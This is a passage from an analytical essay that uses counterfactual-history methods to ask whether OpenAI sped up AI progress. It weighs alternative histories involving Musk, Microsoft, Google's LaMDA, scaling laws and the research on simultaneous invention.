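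OpenAI would still have existed if Musk had run it as a company or merged it with Tesla, so neither history is the world without OpenAI that the critic wants. Musk thought the laboratory needed billions of dollars a year to catch up with Google, so he might have made it move faster. Constant conflict with the staff could also have slowed it down. The emails show that Musk nearly took control, but they are little help in predicting how fast OpenAI would have moved under him.

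### Microsoft, ChatGPT and Altman's dismissal

In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion the following year. Microsoft could plausibly have said no, in which case Altman would presumably have gone to the other investors whom Brockman had found. It is much less plausible that OpenAI would have refused all large investors, because its leaders believed that they could not do their work without the money. A draft reply to Musk from October 2022, which OpenAI also published, says that the company "saw no alternative to a structure change" given the capital it needed. A critic who imagines a small, donor-funded OpenAI in 2020 also has to imagine that its leaders believed otherwise.

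Altman recalls in *Ten years* that OpenAI's policy of releasing early versions of its technology was "quite controversial at the time". He doesn't name the opponents or say whether any of them wanted to hold back ChatGPT in particular. His email about Stability, sent two months before ChatGPT's launch, suggests that he was keen to release things before rivals did, so it is hard to believe that OpenAI would have withheld the chatbot permanently. A delay of a few months needs much less explanation, since the employees who bet on the number of early users plainly didn't expect the launch to be a major event.

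The last decision is unusual because the alternative briefly became real. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman for a lack of candour, then took him back within a week under pressure from employees, an episode mentioned in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. One counterfactual is that the board never fires him. Hardly anyone expected the firing, so this fits Levy's corollary very well, but it may change little because Altman came back anyway. The other is that the dismissal stands. The board had favoured this and acted on it, but for the dismissal to last, the critic has to change how a large part of the staff behaved or suppose that the directors would have accepted the damage. ChatGPT was also a year old by then, so removing Altman could affect how fast OpenAI moved afterwards but couldn't undo any acceleration that had already happened.

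The table ranks one alternative for each decision by how close it came.

| Rank | Alternative | Who favoured it | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI accepts Musk's terms (2017) | Musk, and for a time Brockman and Sutskever | Brockman and Sutskever drew back on the point of commitment |
| 2 | Altman stays dismissed (2023) | The board | The board fired him, then gave way to the staff |
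| 3 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT some months later (2022) | Perhaps those who disliked early releases | Unclear, but it needs only a change of schedule |
| 4 | Open Philanthropy refuses the grant (2017) | Unclear | Unclear, but it needs only one organisation to decide differently |
| 5 | Microsoft declines to invest (2019) | Unclear | Unclear, and both companies had reasons to make a deal |
| 6 | Nobody founds OpenAI (2015) | Neither Musk nor Altman in their emails that November | They argued about its legal form, not its existence |

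The evidence for the first two places is much better than for the middle three, whose order is mostly a judgement about how many other things would have to change. For example, an email from a Microsoft executive who had nearly blocked the investment would move the alternative in which it was blocked higher.

This ranking weakens the OpenAI claim, because the two closest alternatives leave a large and ambitious OpenAI in place and the one the claim needs comes last. The critic would do better to argue that OpenAI could easily have run short of money or ideas before GPT-3. That version keeps the company's early research, so the delay to AGI may be smaller, but it doesn't require the founders to stop worrying about Google.

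### Does the rule favour accidents over deeper causes?

Small, realistic changes to history tend to be accidents or decisions by individuals, such as a missed shot, a sudden illness or an undelivered message. But most theories of international relations are about structural causes, such as the balance of power or the way countries are governed, and Lebow points out that changing these requires large changes to history. An analyst who follows the minimal-rewrite rule strictly may therefore focus on Musk's temper and Altman's ambition and neglect structural causes such as the price of computer chips.

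Leaving out structural explanations of AI progress would be a serious omission. Sutskever himself gave one in July 2017, when he argued that the simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough computing power to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. If he was right, any well-equipped laboratory might have done what OpenAI did. But no small change to 2015 would stop chips from improving, and no single decision would lead to a history in which nobody worried about AI risk.

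Levy responds that a small change can still support a structural conclusion, as it did in Harvey's study of Gore. If an analyst removes one leader and the outcome stays the same, that is evidence that deeper causes mattered more than the leader.

This answers the charge that the rule decides the result in advance, but it doesn't identify which other causes were sufficient. If AGI arrives on schedule without OpenAI, the analyst learns only that something else was enough, which could be cheap chips, Google's money or the habit of publishing research openly. To separate these, the analyst has to make larger changes to the past or compare other real cases.

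Schroeder thought the difficulty went deeper, because a major change alters so much that the new history no longer helps explain the old one, while a minor change alters too little to explain anything important. Refusing the Open Philanthropy grant, for example, is one of the easiest changes to imagine, and perhaps for that reason it might have made hardly any difference to when AGI arrives. Removing deep learning would certainly make a difference, but it would also remove OpenAI and GPT-3, so the original question could no longer be asked.

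Levy replies that Schroeder underestimates how much can follow from a chance event. He cites the 1914 assassination, the 2000 election and battles that could easily have gone the other way. He also points to research on path dependence, the tendency of early events to shape later ones because each step makes it harder to turn back. And the analyst learns something about what did matter even from a small change that makes no difference.

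Levy's two best-known examples are less secure than he suggests. Schroeder believed that the First World War was unavoidable, so he would not have accepted that the archduke's survival changes much, and in Harvey's counterfactual Gore goes to war anyway. Levy does establish that small changes can have large effects when something amplifies them. In OpenAI's case, the critic has to identify what amplifies the change. One candidate is the GPT-3 paper, if Karpathy's reaction to it was typical and other laboratories would not have reached the same conclusion for years without it.

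Another option is to start from the outcome, as Schroeder did, and ask what would have had to change to prevent it. For the First World War, he decided that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult. A critic of OpenAI could start from a five-year delay to AGI and work backwards. If the delay requires only that OpenAI runs out of money in 2019, the company seems to bear a lot of responsibility. It seems to bear much less if Google also has to ignore its own language models and investors have to lose interest in AI.

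Counting changes can mislead, though, and Lebow cares more about what kind they are. In his example, some historians think medieval governments could have slowed the Black Death with public health measures. That single change would have required the authorities to believe that people could affect the spread of disease, and to have the power to restrict trade against the wishes of rich merchants. Several small, realistic changes may be more plausible than one that requires so much else to be different. Lebow also rejects arbitrary changes, such as giving Cleopatra an uglier nose so that Antony never falls for her, because nothing in the situation would have brought them about.

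By this standard, a critic could reasonably prefer a history in which Musk leaves, Open Philanthropy refuses its grant and Microsoft declines to invest over one in which nobody founds OpenAI. Each of those events fits the circumstances, and together they could have stopped the company before GPT-3. But requiring several events makes the history less probable. If Open Philanthropy's refusal and Microsoft's each had an independent 30 per cent chance, both would have happened only 9 per cent of the time, even taking Musk's real departure as given.

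## What else would have changed, and who would have done the work instead

If the founders had never started OpenAI in 2015, or the company had run out of money in 2019, its researchers, donors and competitors would still have existed, and the critic has to say what they would have done instead. Cotenability requires these extra assumptions to fit with one another and with OpenAI's absence.

### Two histories that undermine themselves

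The economic historian Robert Fogel imagined the United States without railways to calculate how much they had contributed to the country's growth. In his alternative history, other kinds of transport took their place, including a larger network of canals and eventually the car. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country with the knowledge to build cars would also have been able to build railways.

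Levy uses this as an example of failed cotenability, though he suggests in a footnote that laws, financial regulations or political pressure might have blocked railways but not the alternatives. That would make the history consistent, but Fogel would then have to work out what else such a government would have blocked.

In Lebow's example, if Richard Nixon had beaten Kennedy in the close presidential election of 1960, there might have been no Soviet missiles in Cuba two years later. Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, and he would not have had Robert McNamara as defence secretary to argue for restraint. These differences suggest that Nixon would have bombed the missile sites, where Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. But they also suggest that he might well have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro in April 1961. If those forces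 had removed Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

Mueller's counterfactual of a Cold War without nuclear weapons has a similar fault. He goes through the crises that actually happened, including the Cuban missile crisis, and asks whether they would have ended differently without the bomb. Lebow replies that Khrushchev would have had little reason to send conventional missiles to Cuba, because they could not have deterred an American invasion and might have provoked one.

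In the Nixon example, the trait that makes the air strike plausible also removes the situation that would call for it. Claims about OpenAI can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a critic argues that OpenAI sped up AI because its researchers believed in large neural networks earlier and more strongly than others did. Without OpenAI, those researchers would still exist. They would presumably still believe in large networks, and some of them would work at Google.

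Lebow reports that Elster thought only a narrow range of theories could support a counterfactual, because the theory had to be weak enough to allow the change to the past and strong enough to give a clear result. If a theory holds that cheap computing and fear of Google were bound to produce something like OpenAI, we can use it to predict a replacement confidently, but it makes OpenAI's absence hard to explain. A theory that everything depended on who happened to meet whom in 2015 easily allows for that absence, but gives us no way to predict what would have followed.

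### Where the people and the money would have gone

The critic first needs an enabling counterfactual, a further change that explains why OpenAI is missing. Where its staff would have gone depends on that explanation. In an email from the lawsuit, sent around the time of the public announcement, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to everyone on the team. If those offers had worked, OpenAI might have collapsed within weeks, but DeepMind would have gained the team. If OpenAI had instead run out of money in the summer of 2019, its researchers would already have built GPT-2 and would have taken that experience to their next employers.

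Ilya Sutskever is the easiest to place because he already worked at Google and only had to turn OpenAI down to stay there. He had joined in 2013, when Google bought the small company he had formed with his doctoral supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, and another student. In 2014 he was the lead author of a Google paper on translation that used one neural network to process the original sentence and another to produce the translation.

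Dario Amodei, who led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, had worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu before moving to Google. He left Google for OpenAI in 2016, but he too could have stayed. His sister Daniela worked at the payments company Stripe until 2018 and might never have entered the field.

John Schulman, who later led the work on ChatGPT, was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and reward. DeepMind was the best-known laboratory in that field, so it was an obvious alternative for him, although working there would not have led him straight to chatbots.

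Alec Radford is the critic's best example. He was first author on the GPT and GPT-2 papers, and he came from Indico, a small Boston start-up, without a doctorate. He had already published well-known work on generating images, so a large laboratory could have hired him. But Radford seems more likely than Sutskever to have ended up without a large supply of computing power.

These careers suggest that removing OpenAI would have made Google stronger, but they don't show that Google would have used the same people as OpenAI did. OpenAI put them in one organisation with few other commitments and let them use a large share of its computers on a single model. Google's AI researchers largely chose their own projects and shared the computers with many colleagues. A critic can therefore still claim that OpenAI's focus mattered, as long as the claim doesn't assume that these people's talent would have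 been lost without the company.

Google depended even less on the early donations to OpenAI than on OpenAI's staff. The gifts from Musk and Open Philanthropy were tiny beside the roughly $26 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on research and development in 2019. Outside estimates put GPT-3's computing bill at about $5 million to $12 million, less than 0.05% of that budget. The donations funded AI work outside Google, so without them there might have been fewer independent laboratories, but Google would have had all the money it needed.

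If OpenAI had never existed, Anthropic wouldn't have either, because its founders, including the Amodeis and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI to start it. Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out and had decided not to release it. This is good evidence that another company would soon have had the same product in a smaller counterfactual, where OpenAI exists but doesn't release ChatGPT in 2022. It is little help in judging what would have happened without OpenAI, because the people who built Claude had learned much of what they knew about large language models at OpenAI.

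### Could Google have been cautious and just as fast?

One tempting alternative history assumes that Google would have stayed cautious about releasing its models, because no rival was forcing it to hurry. It also assumes that Google would have enlarged them just as fast, because it had the researchers, chips and money. On those assumptions, the research would have gone ahead on schedule without the public frenzy, and OpenAI deserves the blame for the race.

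The two assumptions conflict if competition drives Google. A company that feels no pressure to release a chatbot might also feel no pressure to spend more each year on training one. To keep both assumptions, the critic has to give Google a separate motive for each. Scientific ambition and internal uses could push it to build larger models, while fear for its reputation could stop it from releasing them. This is possible, and Google did behave that way with PaLM in April 2022. But GPT-3 had been public for almost two years by then, so PaLM doesn't show that Google would have scaled without a rival.

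A company's caution can also create rivals, because employees who want to release a product may leave and build their own. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes how two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed the company to release their chatbot. After management stalled, they quit and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. A counterfactual in which Google holds its chatbots back for years because it faces no rival must therefore also assume that frustrated employees stay or can't find investors.

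Lebow finds a similar omission in Ferguson's argument about a larger German army, because Ferguson never asked how France and Russia would have responded. If each had enlarged its own army by only half as much, the German general staff would have faced the same problem as before.

Other combinations are easier to defend. A critic can say that rivalry drives both scaling and release, so Google would have been slow at both. A defender of OpenAI can say that Google was already moving toward both. Both stories are consistent, so choosing between them requires evidence about what Google was like.

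### How Harvey replaced George W. Bush

Historians face the same task when they imagine history without a particular leader. Lebow gives the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. To find out how much he mattered to the end of the Cold War, a researcher has to study the other candidates for the job, their earlier policies and commitments, and the political and economic situation they would have inherited.

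Harvey's book on the Iraq War is the fullest example of the method. Most accounts blame the 2003 invasion on President Bush and the neoconservatives around him, who favoured using American power to remove hostile regimes. Harvey pointed out that if the war could not have happened without them in the White House, then a Gore presidency should have been enough to prevent it.

Dawisha, in *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, summarises Harvey's evidence. Gore was a hawk who said in 2000 that there could be no comprehensive peace while Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and in 2002 that America should meet global threats "with others, if possible; alone if we must". Long appendices collect similar statements by Gore and his likely advisers. The intelligence agencies would have made the same mistakes about Iraqi weapons under either president. Saddam would also have remained deliberately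 vague about his weapons, because he wanted Iran and Israel to think he still had some.

Harvey also had to explain how these conditions would have led to a decision to invade. *President Al Gore and the 2003 Iraq War* (Harvey 2012) explains this through path dependence and momentum. Gore would have wanted weapons inspectors back in Iraq, which meant going to the United Nations and backing the demand with a threat of force. Each step would have been reasonable, but would have made it harder to stop short of war.

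Several specialists were unconvinced. In the same symposium as Dawisha, the political scientist John Ehrenberg argues that Harvey changed too much. The closest comparison for testing whether the neoconservatives mattered is a Bush administration without them, because putting Gore in the White House changes the whole presidency. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether the release of ChatGPT mattered should remove the release and leave OpenAI in place.

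Saunders (2013) thinks Harvey overlooked how seriously Gore took nation-building, for which Bush had shown disdain. This belief can make a leader more ambitious, but it can also give him a reason not to invade, because he expects to have to rebuild the country and knows how hard that will be. A reader commenting on her article adds that Gore said in January 2003 that the war should not begin, though Gore was then a private citizen with no decision to make.

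In *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, Harvey (2012) responds to doubts Lebow raised in a review of his book. Lebow suggested that Gore might have handled Afghanistan differently. Harvey replies that a quicker success there would have freed attention for Iraq. Lebow also warned against taking politicians at their word. Harvey agrees that their statements aren't sufficient evidence, but notes that far more of them support his conclusion than the opposite one.

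Lebow's doubt about public opinion is harder to dismiss. Americans were worried about Iraq partly because the Bush administration had spent months warning them about it. If Gore had been president, that campaign might not have happened, and the pressure on him would have been weaker. Harvey answers that Democrats had been warning about Iraqi weapons for years and that Bush's support rose when he took the more moderate route through the United Nations. That answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show how worried the public would have been without the campaign.

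Anyone studying Google has to watch for the same mistake. Much of the pressure on Google in 2023 came from OpenAI, so a counterfactual without OpenAI has to leave that pressure out. The useful evidence about Google comes from before ChatGPT, and for some questions from before GPT-3 or even GPT-2.

### Google and DeepMind before ChatGPT

By 2022 Google and DeepMind had built several models that could have supported a public chatbot. The table gives their sizes in parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training. For comparison, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

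| Model | When its makers announced it | Parameters | Public access before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (Google) | October 2019 | 11 billion | Anyone could download it |
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | None |
| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | 137 billion | Small demonstrations from August 2022 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | None |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | None |

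De Freitas and Shazeer had worked on the chatbot Meena, and LaMDA was its successor. Google published T5, a language model that was not a chatbot, for researchers to use, so the company had no general policy of keeping language models secret. In September 2022, DeepMind also described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with human feedback, much as OpenAI was training ChatGPT.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, later worked at Google and now runs Microsoft's AI division, says that LaMDA was "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*. He has some reason to flatter a project from his time at Google, but Fortune (2023) reports that Google later used LaMDA as the basis for Bard, which supports his claim about the technology. Google therefore had the underlying model at least a year and a half before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

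Google's leaders believed in AI but did not expect a chatbot to matter so much so soon. At Stanford in 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that he had seen the technology's importance years earlier but had a "different sense of the trajectory in mind". He also said that the public's sudden interest had surprised the company (Business Insider, 2024). This is a recollection, but it is slightly embarrassing for the head of an AI company, which makes it more credible than a boast would be.

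For much of this period DeepMind gave priority to other work, most famously programs that mastered games and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It trained Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, in November and December 2020 and published nothing about it for a year. That fits the idea of a laboratory working quietly towards AGI, but it also shows that DeepMind was willing to train a model of that size without any plan to sell it.

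People inside Google disagreed about what to do with the chatbots. De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to demonstrate their system publicly and add it to Google Assistant, the company's voice helper. Digital Trends' *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, says they told colleagues that the system could transform how people searched the internet and used computers. They lost the argument, in which their role was that of the advisers arguing for war in Harvey's terms.

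Google had several reasons to refuse to release a chatbot. When it announced Meena, it said it was withholding a public demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. A chatbot that invents facts also embarrasses a company people trust for search results more than it embarrasses a start-up. And most of Google's income came from advertisements, many of which appear beside search results, so a chatbot that answered questions directly could reduce the number of people who saw them.

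The novelist Robin Sloan, who had tried one of Google's writing tools, told Fortune (2023) that he believed the company was being "thoughtful and cautious". But Google had ousted prominent researchers who were examining the risks of language models, according to the same article, so its caution wasn't simply a concern for safety. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom the company dismissed in 2022, had also given management a new example of the trouble a chatbot could cause when he published conversations with LaMDA, which he believed was sentient.

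Google was moving LaMDA towards public use, but slowly and under tight control. When Pichai presented it in May 2021, he spoke of bringing better conversation to Google's search engine, Assistant and office software. In August 2022 the company began letting small groups of people try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which limited them to a few narrow tasks.

Pichai now says that Google was closer to launching a chatbot than this suggests. At a conference in October 2025, he said that in a different world the company would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". He admitted in the same answer, NDTV reports, that the product still had many problems and that people would not yet have accepted it from Google.

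There are good reasons to doubt Pichai's estimate of a few months. He was speaking three years later, just after his host had reminded the audience that a small company had overtaken Google. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* also reports that after ChatGPT, management declared a "code red" and moved several teams to speed up AI work. Even with that effort, Google took almost four months to open Bard to the public. It is hard to believe that Google would have launched about as quickly without a competitor to catch up to.

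Even if Pichai is right, his estimate, like the six-month guess on LessWrong, applies only to a world in which OpenAI holds back ChatGPT, not to one in which nobody founded OpenAI.

### What Google had done without OpenAI's example

OpenAI's influence on Google's language models goes back further than GPT-3. DeepMind adapted Gopher's design from GPT-2. When Google announced Meena, it compared the system's size and training data with GPT-2's. In 2018 Google made one version of BERT, the language model it later used in its search engine, the same size as OpenAI's first GPT so that researchers could compare the two. Google's work after mid-2018 therefore can't count as fully independent evidence, though these links don't show that Google copied OpenAI. Influence also ran the other way, since every GPT model used Google's transformer.

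Work from before the first GPT is more useful, and there is a surprising amount of it. In November 2015, a month before OpenAI's announcement, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google described training a network on unlabelled text and then adapting it to a particular task, the same basic method GPT later used. In January 2017, Shazeer and his colleagues at Google published language networks with up to 137 billion parameters. These needed much less computation than their size suggests, because each word used only a small part of the network. Still, some people at Google were clearly interested in very large language models more than a year before OpenAI published the first GPT.

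Google had not combined these ideas in one very large general-purpose model. Its largest model of the ordinary kind before GPT-3 was T5, which had a sixteenth as many parameters as GPT-3. In June 2020, a month after the GPT-3 paper, Google researchers described a translation system with 600 billion parameters, again with only a small part in use at a time. They must have begun work on it before they could read about GPT-3. This is the best evidence that Google would have kept building larger models without OpenAI's example, though a translation system would not have shown that a large model could write essays and computer code on request.

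### Microsoft, Nvidia, Baidu and the rest

The other large-model projects of these years look less like independent replacements. In August 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia announced an enlarged version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters. Nvidia wanted to show what its chips could do, so it might have enlarged another model, such as Google's BERT, if GPT-2 had not existed.

Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model called Turing-NLG in February 2020, three months before GPT-3 but a year after GPT-2 and seven months after Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The company's motive is better documented than most because an internal email became public in the American government's competition case against Google. In the email, sent in June 2019, chief technology officer Kevin Scott told chief executive Satya Nadella that he was very worried about Google's lead. Microsoft had needed about six months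 to reproduce BERT because its computers were inadequate, and Scott thought the company was several years behind in large-scale machine learning.

Without OpenAI, Scott would still have feared Google, and Microsoft might have spent the billion dollars on its own researchers or another start-up. But by Scott's own account Microsoft was well behind, so it is more plausible as the funder of a replacement laboratory than as the replacement itself.

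Baidu's early work on scaling was more independent of OpenAI's than its later models suggest. In December 2017 its researchers published measurements showing that the errors of neural networks fall predictably as the amount of training data grows, in language as well as in images and speech. OpenAI published its better-known results on the same subject in January 2020. But Baidu did not build a giant language model straight away. Its 260-billion-parameter model came in December 2021, after GPT-3 had shown that such a model was worth building. Knowing that larger networks would work better was evidently not enough to make a company pay for one.

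Most other projects of 2021 also followed GPT-3. Huawei announced a Chinese model with up to 200 billion parameters in April, and the Israeli company AI21 offered developers one with 178 billion in August. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, had formed in 2020 with the explicit aim of making an open copy of GPT-3. How quickly these groups followed is relevant to other questions, but their work can't show that anyone else would have built such a model without GPT-3's example.

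### The likely replacement

Google is the obvious candidate for the replacement laboratory, the organisation that would have done OpenAI's work if OpenAI had not. It clearly had the ability, and almost all the evidence is against the claim that only OpenAI could have built GPT-3. Google had the transformer, the chips and, by January 2017, researchers working on very large language models. Without OpenAI, it would probably also have kept Sutskever and Amodei.

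Google's willingness to scale is less certain. Its record before GPT-3 shows steady growth and no objection to very large networks, but it doesn't show anyone in charge deciding to spend heavily on one general-purpose model just to see what it could do. The later models suggest that Google would spend this way once somebody had demonstrated the result, and Karpathy's reaction to the GPT-3 paper suggests why a demonstration was useful. A critic can fairly claim that Google would have reached GPT-3's level later, but the evidence doesn't establish that it would have been years later, especially with OpenAI's strongest believers in scale still on Google's staff.

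The critic's argument has the most support on the question of release. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021, and two of its creators urged the company to launch it, but Google chose small, restricted trials. Without a rival, it could easily have kept to such trials for some time after November 2022.

Google's reluctance alone doesn't determine when the public would have first used a capable chatbot, because another company could have released one. Suppose Google has a 50 per cent chance of launching by some date, and three smaller companies have a 20 per cent chance each. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one launch is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 74 per cent. If the smaller companies would all wait for Google to go first, the chance stays at 50 per cent. Character.AI's founders left Google because they did not want to wait, which makes independent decisions more plausible.

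A launch might not have had the same effect, though. Character.AI opened to the public more than two months before ChatGPT, and Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 in the United States in August 2022. Neither set off a comparable rush of users or investment. So two organisations may have split the work, with Google building the models and a smaller company, perhaps run by former Google employees, getting the public interested in them. The boom would then plausibly have come later than 2022. AGI would be delayed by years only if Google's research also needed the boom, or GPT-3, to keep growing.

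## Which theory of AI progress carries the claim, and how long a delay it allows

Whether Google needed the boom, or GPT-3, to keep building larger models depends on what drives AI progress. A critic therefore has to rely on generalisations about how money, computing power and ideas turn into better AI. Levy considers counterfactual analysis even more dependent on theory than ordinary empirical research is. The critic's generalisations need support from other cases to meet the test of theoretical consistency. The alternative history also has to fit measured regularities, which is the test of statistical consistency.

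Lebow describes a counterfactual that does well on the statistical test. The historian Jay Winter wanted to know how the First World War's British dead were spread across age groups, so he had to estimate how many men would have died anyway. He used death rates from Prudential's life insurance policies to project what the rates would have been in 1914–18 without a war, then compared the result with the actual deaths. This works because peacetime death rates change slowly and insurers have recorded many deaths. Levy mentions American football, where analysts can give each team's chance of winning at any point in a game because they have data on so many other games, whereas there has been only one AI boom.

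The psychologist Robyn Dawes wanted to allow counterfactual inferences only where statistics of this kind exist. Levy thinks that goes too far and accepts documents and case studies as well. He asks what statistics could show whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq as president. George Breslauer, a specialist in Soviet politics who wrote a chapter for Tetlock and Belkin's volume, shared Lebow's doubts about the theoretical test because social science has few established laws.

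According to Lebow, Breslauer found that during the Cold War, scholars of the Soviet Union commonly invented counterfactuals to suit their own school of thought. American policymakers who believed that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion accepted weak counterfactuals that agreed with them. Richard Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller added that neither the theory that the Soviet Union was expansionist nor the rival theory that it was defensive was stated in a form that evidence could refute. Evidence can't refute "AGI was coming anyway" or "OpenAI started the race" either, unless someone attaches numbers to them.

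Levy's solution is to use generalisations that hold only under certain conditions, and to let different theories support different links in the argument. The OpenAI claim has at least four links: OpenAI's example attracts money, the money buys computing power, the computing power produces better models, and better models lead to AGI. AI researchers have something close to a law for the third link, but very little for the first.

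### What scaling laws leave out

The closest thing to a law of AI progress is the scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) measures performance by loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts the next word better. It reports that loss falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11 per cent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Some of the paper's trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a far better record than any theory in international relations has.

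DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) corrected part of the result. It showed that laboratories had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, though both were trained with the same amount of computation. The advice changed within about two years, but performance still improved predictably with more computation.

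A scaling law predicts the loss if somebody trains a model of a certain size on a certain amount of text. It doesn't predict when anybody will pay for that training, as Baidu's four-year wait after its own measurements showed. It also doesn't specify the loss at which a model becomes AGI.

Much of the growth in computing power used to train AI came from larger budgets rather than cheaper chips. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If the computation used in training grew about fivefold a year, spending accounts for a little over half of that growth on a logarithmic scale (ln 2.4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.54). A critic therefore needs a theory of why companies decided to spend so much more.

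A participant in a 2023 online debate about Anthropic described two extreme theories of investment. In the first, ChatGPT created as much excitement as the field could absorb, and growth was then limited only by how quickly money and people could arrive, so releasing ChatGPT three months later would have delayed the whole boom by three months. In the second, investors respond to what the best AI systems can visibly do, so ChatGPT's release date hardly matters as long as GPT-4 still comes out in March 2023. The participant guessed that the truth lay between the two, partly because revenue depends on how good the products are and how long customers have had to adopt them.

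The first theory helps explain why the boom began with ChatGPT, even though developers had been able to pay for access to GPT-3 since 2020. The second helps explain why companies that already had plenty of money, such as Google, were building large models before the boom. The length of the delay depends on how much each theory explains, which nobody can estimate from a single boom.

### Compute-constrained and insight-constrained worlds

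The LessWrong commenter who guessed at a delay of three to seven years described two deliberately unrealistic models of AI progress and placed the real world closer to the second.

In the compute-constrained model, the arrival date of AGI depends only on when computing power becomes cheap enough. Chip prices fall at the same rate with or without OpenAI, so OpenAI doesn't change that date. It only brings forward the intermediate systems, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, which give safety researchers something to study and the public some warning. The commenter calls OpenAI's work on AI capabilities "strictly good" under this model.

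In the insight-constrained model, the price of computing power is irrelevant. Researchers have to take a series of steps, more or less in order, such as inventing the transformer, developing RLHF and scaling GPT-2 up to GPT-3. OpenAI took some of these steps early and drew attention to them, so it brought AGI itself closer. Under this model, the commenter gives OpenAI no credit for alerting the world with ChatGPT, because somebody would have released such a system eventually. The commenter therefore thought OpenAI had been mostly harmful.

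Neither model includes OpenAI's influence on other companies' spending. The computing power a laboratory can use is its budget divided by the price of computing, so even if progress depended only on computing power, a laboratory that persuaded others to increase their budgets would bring AGI closer. OpenAI would have had no such effect only if every company had already been spending as much as it ever would.

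The insight-constrained model also exaggerates the delay if researchers can work on several steps at once. Suppose that without OpenAI the scaling step comes four years late, but AGI also needs an unrelated discovery that comes three years after the scaling step's original date either way. AGI is then one year late, not four. The full delay carries over only if nobody can make progress on the later steps until someone has taken the missing one.

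Scaling up GPT-2 was hardly an insight in the usual sense. The commenter describes progress as coming from "new insights plus trying out old, but expensive, ideas", and GPT-3 belongs mostly with the expensive ideas. Expensive experiments get cheaper each year, so a world with few believers in scale would not have to wait forever for GPT-3.

### How long an idea waits for someone else

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that there are always enough able people, so once a culture has the necessary tools and ideas, somebody will make the discovery.

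Robert Merton took this further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He thought independent discovery was the normal pattern, and that many discoveries look like the work of one person only because others working on the same problem stopped when they read about the result. He still thought geniuses mattered, because one genius could make many discoveries that others would have made separately. The physicist Lord Kelvin shared at least 32 of his discoveries with a total of 30 other scientists, so replacing him would have taken many people. OpenAI could have mattered in the same way, even if others would have made each of its advances separately.

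The wait was sometimes long in Merton's data. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, and the discoverers were within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases but ten years or more apart in about a third. Merton's data and Ogburn and Thomas's list also leave out discoveries that only one person ever made, which are the cases a critic of OpenAI would most like to count.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price modelled multiple discovery in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people each picking one of 1,000 apples at random. About 37 per cent of the apples go to nobody, 37 per cent to one person and 26 per cent to several people. The numbers of apples picked by two, three or four people are close to Merton's counts of discoveries made by that many people. If we remove one person, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody else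 picked the same apple (0.999⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37). So even a theory that explains multiple discovery quite well leaves a substantial chance that nobody takes a particular step for some time.

The chance looks much smaller for the basic idea behind GPT. In January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT, a method that trains a network to predict words in ordinary text and then adapts it to other tasks. In February a group led from the Allen Institute for AI published ELMo, which also reused what a network had learned by predicting words. OpenAI published GPT in June, so three groups had reached closely related methods within five months.

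GPT-3 is a harder case than calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently, because someone had to approve spending millions of dollars to build it. Research on simultaneous invention suggests that other people would have thought of building a much larger GPT, and some at Google probably already had. That research is less helpful for predicting when a manager would have approved the budget.

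### A lower level or a slower rate

Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so doubling either has the same effect. It combines money, chips and ideas in one number. We can use it to work out what a delay of a given length requires, but not to determine when AGI arrives.

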